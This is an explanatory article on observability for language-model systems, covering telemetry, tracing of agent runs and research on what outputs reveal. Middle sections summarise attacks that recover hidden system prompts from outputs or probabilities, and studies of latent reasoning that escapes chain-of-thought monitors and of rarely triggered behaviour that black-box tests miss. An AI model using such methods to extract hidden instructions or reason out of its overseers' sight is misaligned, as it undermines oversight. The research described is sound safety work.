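# What "observability" means for large language model systems: logging, tracing and internal inspection

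## What observability meant before language models, and how the word is used now

Observability is how well people can work out what is happening inside a system from what they can record of it. The word comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes, and software companies began using it in the 2010s. People who work with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use it for different activities. Application developers mean recording what a deployed program did: the text that went into the model, the text that came out, how long it took and how much it cost. Some interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside models, mean examining the numbers a model computes while producing an answer.

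These groups read different data and often need different permissions to get at it. The reason lies in how a language model works.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the user's text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on them and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The numbers the model computes in these layers are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta released for anyone to download, has 32 layers, and each layer passes on 4,096 numbers for every token. That makes about 131,000 numbers for a token of perhaps four letters, not counting the larger set each layer computes within itself.

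After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 would give them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Halving the temperature would raise the first to about 87%. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

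The same question can produce a different answer the next time, so anyone who wants to investigate an answer later is better off with a saved copy than asking again. Serving software also normally discards the activations, apart from some that it keeps for a while to speed up the next tokens. Saving every conversation therefore doesn't save the computation behind it, but someone with the model's weights (the fixed numbers that training produced) can run the same tokens through the model and compute very nearly the same activations again.

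Most applications add more software around the model. The company running the application usually puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that users often never see, before the user's text. It may also let the model make tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search a database or issue a refund. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. An agent is a system that repeats this cycle, with the model's output determining each next action.

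Suppose an online shop uses such an agent to handle complaints. When a customer writes in about a late parcel, the agent looks up the customer's orders, fetches the refund policy and refunds the wrong order. Every server is running and every call returns promptly, so the usual signs of trouble are absent.

### From control theory to distributed software

The engineer Rudolf Kálmán coined the term "observability" in 1960, according to O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the opening chapter of a 2022 textbook by Charity Majors, Liz Fong-Jones and George Miranda. He used it to mean how well someone can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. Here, a system's state is the set of variables that, together with any later inputs, determine what the system does next. For a car on a straight road, the state might be its position and speed. A record of the speedometer alone never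 reveals the position, because cars that set out from different towns can give identical readings.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, concluded that the relations between a linear system's inputs and outputs determine only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable (inputs can steer it). The rest of the system could differ without changing those relations. Control theory has an exact yes-or-no test for whether a linear system is observable. Software engineers still ask whether a system's internal state can be inferred from its outputs, but they don't use that test.

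Software engineers took up the word as they began splitting their programs into smaller services. A monolithic application runs as one program, which a developer can stop and inspect. A distributed application consists of many small services on many machines, and a single click may set off work in dozens of them. Twitter (2013) gave this change as its reason for having an "Observability team". The company by then ran hundreds of services, and the team collected about 170 million measurements every minute. It used them mostly for conventional charts, dashboards (with an average of 47 charts each) and automatic alerts, such as a warning when a value stayed over a threshold for seven minutes out of ten. Twitter also had a system for following individual requests from service to service, which it described as important for debugging but not part of monitoring. By 2016, Twitter listed four pillars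 of the team's work: monitoring, alerting and visualisation, request tracing, and log collection.

Honeycomb, a company that sells tools for investigating software failures, adopted the word separately. Honeycomb's *It's Time to Version Observability* recounts that the company's founders borrowed "observability" in 2016 from the Wikipedia entry on control systems, then spent a couple of years working out how the definition might apply to software. Majors, the textbook author, is one of those founders and has been central to much of the later argument over the word.

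### Logs, metrics and traces

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about itself. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide from Google's research programme on software teams, describes the three main forms of telemetry.

A metric is a number that measures some aspect of the system, usually totalled or averaged over time, such as refunds per hour or the share of requests that fail. A log is a time-stamped record of one event. It can be a line of text, such as DORA's example "User pushed button X", or a structured entry with separate fields for the time, the server and the environment. A trace records everything done to handle one request. It is made up of spans, each of which records one timed step and points to the step that started it. The shop's trace of one customer's complaint would show the model calls, the order lookup, the policy lookup and the refund.

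None of this data exists unless somebody adds code to produce it, which engineers call instrumentation, and whoever writes that code decides what to keep. Metrics use few resources because they discard so much detail. DORA explains the difficulty of keeping more in terms of cardinality, the number of distinct values a field can take. A processor's load runs from 0 to 100, while a field that identifies each of a million users has a million values. A store that keeps a separate running total for every combination of user, server and software version can grow until it stops working properly. Teams that rely on metrics therefore tend to leave such fields out, even though investigators often need them.

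In a good example from O'Reilly's chapter, users complain that requests time out, but the graphs show that even the 99.99th percentile is fast. The question is whether engineers can find the hidden timeouts. At ten million requests a day, a thousand lie beyond the 99.99th percentile, and a chart of percentiles would look the same whether they all came from one customer or were spread over a thousand.

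### Monitoring, observability and the charge of relabelling

Software engineers distinguish monitoring from observability. According to DORA, monitoring relies on "predefined sets of metrics or logs", whereas observability means exploring "properties and patterns not defined in advance". Monitoring requires engineers to decide beforehand which signals matter and which values count as bad. That works for known kinds of failure, such as a full disk, a slow database or a surge in errors.

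O'Reilly's chapter gives a much more demanding definition, under which engineers should be able to understand any state the software gets into, "no matter how novel or bizarre", using outside tools and the data they already have. The strictest condition is that they should not need to ship new code first, since writing code for a particular problem implies that they already knew what to look for.

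Kálmán defined observability in terms of a system and its outputs, without reference to the person reading them. The textbook instead treats it as a matter of how people and technology work together. Bryan Cantrill, then chief technology officer of the cloud company Joyent, gave a reason for this change at a 2018 meeting of practitioners. According to a book from Packt, he argued that software is so complex that nobody can ever know its complete internal state, so a yes-or-no measure would class every real system as not observable. He preferred to define observability as a system's "capability to allow a human to ask and answer questions". This definition is more useful but much vaguer, because it has no threshold and the result depends on who is asking and what they want to know.

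The word's vagueness suits marketing, and engineers suspected early on that vendors had simply renamed monitoring. InfoQ's magazine issue *Observability* credits the engineer Cindy Sridharan with wondering whether observability might be monitoring repackaged. In *Monitoring in the time of Cloud Native*, she explains that she avoided the word because "two buzzwords was one too many", but argues that the difference is real because both the systems and the ways they fail have changed. According to InfoQ's *Observability and the Monitoring of Cloud-Native Applications* (2017), she sees observability as including monitoring along with logs, metrics and tracing.

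There is strong commercial evidence that companies relabelled monitoring as observability. Honeycomb says vendors liked the phrase "three pillars of observability" (metrics, logs and traces) because they already had a product to sell for each. Established firms answered the newcomers with their own definitions; *Reframing and retooling for observability*, by an industry analyst at RedMonk, gives the monitoring company New Relic as an example. The publisher O'Reilly reported in 2021 that its customers' study of observability had grown by 128% in a year, compared with 9% for monitoring. O'Reilly judged the shift to be "largely cosmetic", in a passage reproduced in Changelog's *Observability 5-year retrospective*. In 2022 the research firm Gartner added "observability" to the title of its yearly comparison of performance-monitoring products, according to Honeycomb's *Meet the Author* page.

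Majors concedes most of this. In *From Cloudwashing to O11ywashing* (2025), whose title abbreviates "observability" as "o11y", she describes a panel of executives who took "traditional observability" to mean checking for faults. One of them had paid for a custom tool to see how the service looked to each customer, which was what Majors had always meant by observability. *Is It Already Time To Version Observability?* (Majors, 2024) had proposed numbering the meanings like software releases. According to Honeycomb's fuller account, a company using version 1.0 keeps metrics, logs and traces in separate stores and totals the figures as it records them. Under 2.0, it keeps detailed event records in one store and totals the figures when somebody runs a query.

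Honeycomb sells the 2.0 kind of observability, and RedMonk's analyst noted how closely the product matched Majors's definitions. O'Reilly's authors also acknowledge in their chapter that they are vendors, so both sides have a stake in the dispute. But a team can test the distinction regardless of anyone's motives, by checking whether its existing records explain a failure that nobody foresaw. If the engineers must first add code and wait for the failure to happen again, they had monitoring rather than observability.

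The line between the two is less sharp than it sounds, and sales pitches tend to leave this out.

Detailed event records capture far more than a handful of metrics, though they also depend on someone's earlier guess about what would matter, because no one can query a field that wasn't recorded.

### What the word covers in work on language models

A threshold misses failures like the shop's wrong refund. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) lists others: a wrong answer, a search that fetches the wrong document, a change to a prompt that triples the bill. Honeycomb is a vendor with a commercial interest in stressing such cases, but Sisodia's survey of research, *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), also notes that a model can produce fluent text that is factually wrong while response times and error rates stay normal.

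Definitions of observability for language models mostly carry over the telemetry of the 2010s. *What is LLM observability?*, by Noble, Harkar and Agarwal at IBM (2025), defines it as "collecting real-time data from LLM models or apps". The article calls for metrics of speed, resource use (such as tokens and memory) and behaviour, including whether answers are correct. Unlike delay, correctness requires a judgement by a person or a program. Pozo Ramos's *LLM observability*, written for the programming site Real Python, describes "collecting and correlating telemetry" across prompts, intermediate steps, tool calls, document searches and outputs. Correlation is necessary because a list of model calls does not show which of them belonged to a particular transaction, such as a bad refund. Datadog and Grafana both now use the name "Agent Observability" for tools that trace these applications.

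*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) sorts an agent's records into three "surfaces". The operational surface holds the calls the agent's own code makes, with their arguments, results and timing. The contextual surface holds its traffic with outside systems such as databases and websites. The cognitive surface is meant to capture the agent's "internal deliberations", but it holds only text that goes into or comes out of the model: prompts, answers, confidence estimates and whatever reasoning the model wrote out. It does not include activations.

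Sisodia's scheme does reach inside. It has five layers:

1. Model internals: activations and other internal values, which require white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations.
2. Confidence and calibration: how sure the model's output claims to be, and how well that matches how often it is right.
3. Behavioural monitoring: written reasoning, tool calls and properties of the output.
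4. Operational intelligence: metrics, logs and traces, put into a form that the staff who keep the service running can act on.
5. Infrastructure tracing: timings and memory use on the chips that run the model.

A company that rents a model over the internet can usually work with only the middle three layers, because the internals and the chips belong to whoever hosts the model. Even a host with access to every layer would have trouble linking them, since Sisodia found no existing system that connects signals across layers.

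The research lab Transluce uses the word only for the first layer. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron (a single unit inside a layer) in a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and named "our observability interface" as one application. The lab's code page, *Open & Scalable Technology for Understanding AI Systems*, also offers tools for changing a model's internal features to steer its behaviour, which goes beyond observing.

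The definitions differ in what counts as the system, what people want to know about it and what data they use to find out.

| Source | System | State of interest | Output that people read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman | A process described by equations | The variables that fix its future course | Measured outputs |
| O'Reilly | A company's running software | Any condition it gets into, foreseen or not | Telemetry |
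| Noble and colleagues, Pozo Ramos | An application built on a model | Its speed, cost, reliability and quality | Logs, metrics and traces, with prompts and answers |
| AlSayyad and colleagues | An agent and its tools | Its reasoning and its actions | Code calls, model text, outside traffic |
| Sisodia | Everything from model to chips | Varies by layer | Varies by layer, from activations to chip timings |
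| Choi and colleagues | The model itself | What its neurons respond to | Activations and descriptions of neurons |

Kálmán asked whether someone could recover hidden numbers from visible ones. For the bottom row, a researcher with white-box access can already read every number in the model, and the difficulty is saying what they mean.

Which of these records would explain the refund depends on what the shop wants to know. Logs and traces can show what happened if somebody recorded which orders the lookup returned, what the policy document said, and how much the agent paid and to whom. It is harder to tell which step caused the refund, because a list of steps in order does not show what would have happened had one of them gone differently. The lookup may have returned the wrong order, or the model may have picked the wrong one from a correct list. If the model was at fault, the shop's trace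 cannot show what computation inside the model produced the error. To find out, somebody with the weights would have to run the same tokens through the model again, examine the activations, and change some of them to see whether the agent still chose the wrong order.

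## What can be worked out from a model's outputs alone

A customer of the online shop sees the complaint they typed and the agent's reply, but not the system prompt or the activations. This section uses "observability" in its control-theory sense, which gives a precise way to ask how much such a partial record reveals. A system is observable if its outputs over a finite period are enough to determine its initial state.

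### Kálmán's rank test

The simplest case is a linear system that moves in steps:

x(t+1) = Ax(t)

y(t) = Cx(t)

The state x(t) is a list of n numbers. The matrix A turns each state into the next, and the matrix C turns the state into a reading, y(t). An observer knows A and C but sees only the readings. The first reading is Cx(0), the second is CAx(0), the third is CA²x(0), and so on. Stacking these matrices gives the observability matrix:

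O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CA^(n−1)]

The system is observable exactly when O has rank n, which means none of its n columns is a linear combination of the others. Readings after the nth add no information, because Aⁿ is always a linear combination of lower powers of A.

Suppose the state has two components, and each step multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.8, so A = diag(0.5, 0.8). A sensor that adds the two together has C = [1 1]. If its first two readings are 3 and 1.8, then:

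x₁ + x₂ = 3

0.5x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 1.8

The only solution is (2, 1). The rows of O are [1 1] and [0.5 0.8], and its rank is 2. A sensor with C = [1 0] reads only the first component. The rows of O then become [1 0] and [0.5 0], and its rank falls to 1. The readings are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, whatever the second component's starting value, so more readings would not reveal it.

A system can pass the rank test and still have a state that is hard to estimate in practice. With the adding sensor, an error of 0.03 in the second reading shifts the estimate of x₁ by 0.1. If the two multipliers were 0.79 and 0.8, the rank would still be 2, but the same error would shift the estimate by 3.

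Most language models are not linear, so the test does not directly apply to them. The closest match is Mamba, a family of models that carries a state from token to token using matrices much like A and C. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) treats Mamba's observability in these terms, and the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) describes variants whose matrices have an observable structure built in. The output in this work is the model's full set of scores, whereas someone reading a chatbot's reply sees only the words.

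### A language model as a dynamical system

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether transformers, the design behind most chatbots, are observable. They separate three things:

- The state, x(t), is the text in the model's context window, meaning the last c tokens. Each step drops the oldest token and adds a new one.
- The mental state, φ(x(t)), is the set of activations the model computes from that text, ending in the scores for the next token.
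- The verbal output, u(t), is the token that the software picks from those scores.

The paper's psychological vocabulary is partly a joke. The "feelings" in the title are sequences of activations that an outsider can't tell apart by reading the output, and the paper states that it is not suggesting models are sentient.

A system is observable if its outputs determine the state it started in, and reconstructible if they determine its current state. A language model can be reconstructible without being observable, because the opening prompt eventually drops out of the context window.

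Theorem 1 covers ordinary models, which feed each chosen token back in as text. An observer of such a model can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole state after c steps. This is because each step puts the new token in the newest slot of the window and moves the other tokens along one place. After t steps, the last t slots hold exactly the t tokens that the observer has read, and after c steps those tokens fill the window. An observer who also knows the opening prompt can reconstruct the whole state from the start, and one who has the weights can compute the activations too.

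The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because Liu and colleagues define the state as the text, so anyone with all the text has the state. But it makes clear that someone with the text and the weights could work out everything such a model carries forward from one token to the next.

Theorem 2 concerns models that skip the step of turning activations into a token and instead feed back a list of numbers, Ky(t), where y(t) is the output of φ and K is a matrix. Liu and colleagues prove that some choices of K and φ make such a model neither observable nor reconstructible. They construct a model that produces the same constant output whatever text it starts from, so an observer learns nothing however long they watch. This shows that the guarantee of Theorem 1 does not extend to all models of this kind, though a given model may still have no states that its outputs fail to reveal.

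### Why a hidden prompt breaks observability

Theorem 1 relies on the unknown text eventually leaving the context window. A system prompt never leaves, because the software keeps it at the front of the context for every new token. So although the user knows their own messages and the model's replies, part of the state stays unknown to them for the whole conversation.

A reply may reveal the hidden part of a prompt, but picking each token discards a lot of information. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so it makes the same choice whether three candidate tokens score 2, 1 and 0 or 9, 8.9 and −4. Two system prompts can therefore produce identical text even if the activations differ at every step.

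Liu and colleagues measured how often different hidden prompts produce identical text in GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) and LLaMA-2-7B (Meta, 2023). They shrank the hidden prompt to a single slot and took user prompts from a collection of film-review sentences. For each user prompt, they varied the hidden slot, let the model write up to 100 tokens, and found the largest group of runs with identical text, which would contain only one run if the model were observable.

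| Type | What the hidden slot holds | What the user doesn't know | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One ordinary token, fixed | Which token | 35% | 20% |
| 2 | One fixed list of numbers, the average of ten random tokens | Which average | 70% | 15% |
| 3 | A blend of the m likeliest tokens from the previous step | m, between 1 and 20 | About 80% | About 30% |
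| 4 | A running average of such blends | m, between 1 and 20 | Not observable | Not observable |

Of the 100 hidden tokens tried for Type 1, about 35 led GPT-2 to produce the same text. Different hidden prompts gave different activations, so the runs that produced the same text did differ internally.

A well-chosen user prompt can greatly narrow down what the hidden prompt might be. Liu and colleagues optimised a user prompt to make the outputs differ more, and on GPT-2, with 1,000 possible hidden tokens of Type 1, the largest group of indistinguishable tokens shrank to about 1%. They left open whether a better prompt could reduce every group to one. An ordinary user could not have sent this prompt, because it was a list of numbers with no equivalent in words, and finding it required the model's weights. In the experiments, a hidden prompt could also leave the reply looking harmless at first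 and change it later, so a user who has read only the beginning can't rule out a later change.

The percentages shouldn't be applied to current chatbots. Both models are small and old, and a one-slot prompt affects the output much less than a real system prompt of several pages. There are also far more possible prompts when prompts are longer. LLaMA-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰⁰ prompts of 200 tokens but only 32,000¹⁰⁰ replies of 100 tokens, so under greedy decoding a great many prompts must produce the same reply. Most of those prompts are gibberish, though, and a customer who wants to know whether the shop's agent is instructed to refuse refunds doesn't need the exact wording.

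Greedy decoding probably makes the hidden prompt look safer than it is. When software draws tokens at random instead, an observer who can ask the same question hundreds of times learns how often each word comes up, which a single reply can't show. Those frequencies reveal something about the model's scores.

Recovering a model's internal state is also not enough to understand it. With an open-weight model, the shop's engineers could compute every activation behind the wrong refund and still be unable to explain the error.

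### Where the information goes missing

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, trace limits on observability to mappings that send different states to the same output. More data from that output cannot tell the states apart. A language model applies three mappings in a row: text to activations, activations to probabilities, and probabilities to a token. Work since 2025 suggests that nearly all the information loss happens in the last one.

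Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study the first mapping in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that, with probability one over the random initial weights, two different prompts never give a transformer the same activations at the last token. The distance between the two sets of activations is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of hitting. They rule out the first case with a single example of weights that separate the two prompts, then show that training by gradient descent doesn't move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Because real computers round numbers, they also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, and found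 no collisions.

The theorem also leads to a method for recovering a prompt from a model's activations. The activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so a program can try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the recorded activations, then move to the second. The method recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without a mistake, taking 28 seconds each on average. It needs the activations at every position in some layer. A leaked memory cache might contain these, but a chat reply does not.

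The second mapping loses little either. A model computes the score of token i as w(i)·h, where h is its final list of D activations and w(i) is a fixed list of D weights. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the fact that subtracting one log-probability from another cancels the sum in the probability formula. At a temperature of 1:

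log p(i) − log p(j) = (w(i) − w(j))·h

With j fixed, D different choices of i give D linear equations for the D unknown numbers in h. If the equations are independent, which is the earlier rank condition applied to a single reading, anyone who knows the weights can solve for h exactly, and anyone else can recover it up to an unknown linear transformation. The condition again came close to failing because some equations were almost copies of others, so Nazir and colleagues used 100 more tokens than the theory requires.

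They then trained a second model to turn these recovered numbers back into the prompt. For a chat version of LLaMA-2-7B, it recovered 51% of test prompts word for word, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. The rate was 60% for a set of coding requests but only 13% for a set of conversational prompts. System prompts were much harder to recover. Even after extra training on 50 examples, the overlap between the recovered and true wording scored 51 out of 100 on one collection and 44 on another. The attack also requires the provider to offer either probabilities or enough controls for a user to work them out, and the provider can withdraw either.

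Results are weaker with text alone. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to predict each token from those after it, and gave it one reply at a time. They report "exact match" scores of about 65% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, and 17% for LLaMA-2-7B, on prompts of 25 to 30 tokens. These scores can't be the shares of prompts recovered perfectly, because every perfect recovery would score 100% on token overlap, and the average overlap was lower than the exact match scores, at 64% and 12%. For LLaMA-2-7B, the recovered prompts still scored 84 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, but Nazir and colleagues leave that measure out because it tends to be high for every method.

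### Questions that text cannot settle

Even the most skilled reader can't resolve every uncertainty from a model's text alone. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) considers a supervisor who reads only the text and lacks the resources to check every claim. Suppose the model describes the findings of an obscure 2021 study. The description reads the same whether the study exists or the model made it up, so the supervisor gives it the same reward in both cases. Training on those rewards can't teach the model to answer in one case and decline in the other. This theorem depends on the limit on checking, so it doesn't apply to a supervisor who looks up the study.

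Mason and Anand suggest that providers release the entropy of each token alongside the text. Entropy, −Σ p(i) log p(i), is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In their tests, entropy correctly ranked a random pair of one good and one bad answer about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It beat the text-only methods by a modest 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points at each checking budget they tried. For invented citations, the relationship between entropy and answer quality was reversed.

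Tests before release can also miss behaviour that appears in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) studies models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. If one test input in 10,000 meets the condition, an evaluator who runs 10,000 random tests has a 37% chance of never seeing it. The paper proves that no evaluator limited to inputs and outputs can reliably estimate the risk when the expected number of test inputs that meet the condition is small. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how many real models behave this way.

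### Models that reason without writing

Theorem 2 described an abstract possibility in 2024, but researchers have since built many models that fit its description. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) describes latent chain of thought, in which the model uses the activations from its last layer as the next input at each reasoning step, instead of picking a token, and returns to words only for the answer. A complete record of the conversation therefore no longer contains the model's full state.

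Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to measure how much reasoning could go unseen. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can run between two readable steps, where each operation depends on the one before. In an ordinary transformer, the chain ends at every token. Its depth grows roughly as L(log T + log D), for L layers, T tokens and D activations per layer, so a much longer text adds little. In a recurrent model, which passes activations from token to token, the depth grows roughly as (L + T) log D, which is linear in the length of the text.

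A model's opaque depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes a block of tokens at once and revises it over as many as 48 passes, and each pass feeds lists of numbers to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, put its opaque depth at up to 28.6 times that of the matching ordinary model. When they reduced the information in those lists to the eight likeliest tokens at each position, the model did as well as before on their benchmarks. If the lists count as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a stricter standard that doesn't count blends of several tokens as readable. Engels and colleagues also warn that their finding depends on details of DiffusionGemma's design and training, and may not hold for later models.

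Among models with public weights, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. Outsiders have to rely on what companies say about the depth of the leading closed models. After concerns about the architecture of OpenAI's Astra, the company's chief scientist said the depth of its frontier models was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI never published.

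Ferreira and colleagues tested how much worse monitors perform when they can't read a model's reasoning. They trained models of about a billion parameters to rely on hints in the question, then tried to detect when a hint had changed the answer. On maths problems, monitors that could read written reasoning did better than those that saw only an answer. But a classifier using the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor overall, whether the model had reasoned in words or in numbers. In these small models, evidence of the hint's influence remained even without readable reasoning, but detecting it required access to the activations.

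## Records from production systems: logs, metrics and traces of agent runs

"Observability" here has its software engineering sense. Recomputing a model's activations requires the full text of the conversation, which much tracing software doesn't keep by default.

### The record of one model call

An application usually records a model call as a span, with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats and tools for telemetry, maintains a standard list of these fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes the following, with example values:

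| What the field holds | Example |
|---|---|
| Model the application asked for | gpt-4 |
| Model that answered | gpt-4-0613 |
| Temperature | 0.0 |
| Limit on output tokens | 100 |
| Tokens in and out | 100 and 180 |
| Input tokens read from the provider's cache | 50 |
| Reason the model stopped | "stop" or "length" |
| Type of error, if there was one | "timeout" or "500" |
| Identifier of the response | chatcmpl-123 |

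Customers can request a model by a short name and leave the provider to choose the exact version, so the model that answers can differ from the one requested. If the shop's agent starts behaving differently when nobody has changed its code, engineers can check whether the model version changed. The recorded provider name is less reliable because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format, and OpenTelemetry warns that the name may not match the company whose model answered.

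Latency is the end time minus the start time, so it depends on where the programmer starts and ends the span. Client software often retries automatically when a provider rejects a request. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, notes that if the span leaves out the retries, a rejection followed by a success can look like one fast call, although the user waited for both. A span around the whole operation records the full delay but doesn't by itself show how many attempts there were. For replies that appear on screen as the model writes them, Holloran also recommends recording the time to the first piece of text, which is the delay users notice.

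Token counts can mislead in a similar way. Providers keep a cache of text they have recently processed and charge less for reusing it. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its count of input tokens, whereas Anthropic leaves them out of its main count and reports them separately. Suppose the shop sends each company a prompt of 10,000 tokens, of which 9,000 come from the cache. If the shop charts each company's main figure, OpenAI's call appears as 10,000 tokens and Anthropic's as 1,000. Under OpenTelemetry's convention, the total should include cached tokens, so the shop's code has to add Anthropic's figures together before recording them.

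None of these fields depends on whether the answer was right. A call counts as failed if, for example, the connection times out or the server returns an error, and as successful if the server returns text. The finish reason "stop" normally means that the model finished its answer, and "length" means that it reached the output limit. A reply that gives a customer the wrong deadline for returns can therefore have almost the same record as one that gives the right deadline.

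OpenTelemetry's conventions include an event for recording a judgement of the answer, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, which holds a score, a label and an explanation. Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that this only provides a standard place for the judgement. Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells software that sits between applications and models.

### How a trace links the steps of a run

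Tracing software keeps the steps of one run together, even while the same servers handle other customers' complaints:

1. When a request arrives, the tracing software creates a trace identifier, a random number of 16 bytes, and opens the first span, called the root.
2. Each later step opens a span of its own. The span holds the same trace identifier, a new span identifier of 8 bytes, and the identifier of its parent span.
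3. When a step ends, the software adds the end time and the outcome, and puts the finished span in a buffer.
4. An exporter empties the buffer at intervals and sends the spans over the network, often to a collector. A collector is a separate program that receives telemetry from many sources, filters or changes it, and passes it on to a database.
5. The database groups the spans by trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree. The spans can arrive in any order.

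This works within one program because the tracing software always knows which span is open. If the shop's refund service is a separate program on another machine, the agent has to send the identifiers along with its request. The usual format is Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which packs them into one line of text:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

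The line contains a version number, the trace identifier, the caller's span identifier and a set of flags, which can indicate whether the caller is recording the trace. The refund service reads the line and uses the caller's span as the parent of its own. If a program drops the line, the next one starts a new trace, and no record links the refund to the complaint that caused it.

Agents can also hand part of a job to another agent. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models, the first agent starts this sub-agent through a tool call. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sub-agent's model calls and tool calls appear beneath that tool call in the trace, so an engineer can follow the whole chain of delegation. When several sub-agents run at once, their spans overlap in time, so their durations add up to more than the time the customer waited.

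Anthropic puts the same `prompt.id` on every log event that a user's prompt triggers in Cowork, its agent for office work. The events cover model requests, errors and whether a person approved each tool action. An administrator can use the identifier to collect all the events from one prompt, but the identifier alone does not show which event led to which, as parent pointers would.

### A run in which every step succeeds

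Suppose a customer asks the online shop to take back a kettle bought 45 days ago. The shop used to accept returns for 60 days and recently cut this to 30, but nobody removed the old policy from the collection of documents that its agent searches. The agent finds the old policy, looks up the order, refunds the customer and writes a polite reply. The whole run takes 9.4 seconds:

| Span | Parent | Step | Start (s) | Duration (s) | Outcome |
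|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The agent's whole run | 0.0 | 9.4 | Success |
| 2 | 1 | Retrieve the returns policy | 0.0 | 0.4 | Success |
| 3 | 1 | Model call | 0.4 | 2.5 | Success |
| 4 | 1 | Look up the order | 2.9 | 1.1 | Success |
| 5 | 1 | Model call | 4.0 | 3.0 | Success |
| 6 | 1 | Issue the refund | 7.0 | 0.6 | Success |
| 7 | 1 | Model call | 7.6 | 1.8 | Success |

This trace is useful even if the shop stores none of the text. The three model calls took 7.3 of the 9.4 seconds, or 78%, and a faster order database could save at most 1.1 seconds. The token counts give the cost of the run. The tool names show that a refund went out. The finish reasons show that the first two model calls ended in tool requests and the third in a written reply.

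But nothing in these records distinguishes this refund from a correct one. Retrieving the old policy takes about as long as retrieving the new one, and the search counts as a success because it returned a document. If the shop also leaves out the arguments of tool calls, the engineer can't see which order the agent refunded or how much it paid.

With the text stored, the engineer can follow the decision. Span 2 holds the passage that allows returns for 60 days, and span 4 holds the order date. Span 5's output is the refund request, and span 6's arguments give the amount. Since 45 days is within the 60 allowed, the model correctly applied the policy it had received, and the mistake came from the search.

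To see that, though, the engineer has to know that the limit is now 30 days, which isn't in the trace. Someone who didn't know this would find no mistakes in the run, and neither would a program that checked only whether the agent had followed the retrieved policy. Real traces may have hundreds of steps, and researchers have measured how well people and models find faults in them.

A shop that doesn't want to store customers' messages could record a document's name and version number on span 2, such as "returns-policy, version 3". This contains no personal data and would let an engineer find every other refund based on the same document. OpenTelemetry's conventions have a field for a data source's identifier, but both versions could share an identifier if they are in the same collection, so the shop would have to add its own field in advance.

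Engineers can also use the stored text to test the explanation by taking the exact input of span 5, replacing the old policy with the current one and running the call again. Because the software may pick tokens at random, one run is weak evidence, but if the model refuses the refund in 19 of 20 attempts, the old document very probably caused the original answer. Without the stored text, they would have to reconstruct the system prompt, the customer's message and the tool results from other records, if those exist.

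### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

Two programs can send telemetry in the same format but use different names for the same operation. If one records the refund step as `tool.run` and the other as `function_call`, a search for the first name misses the other program's records. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are meant to prevent this by fixing the names and meanings of fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* covers events, metrics, model calls and agent operations, with additions for particular providers and for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools.

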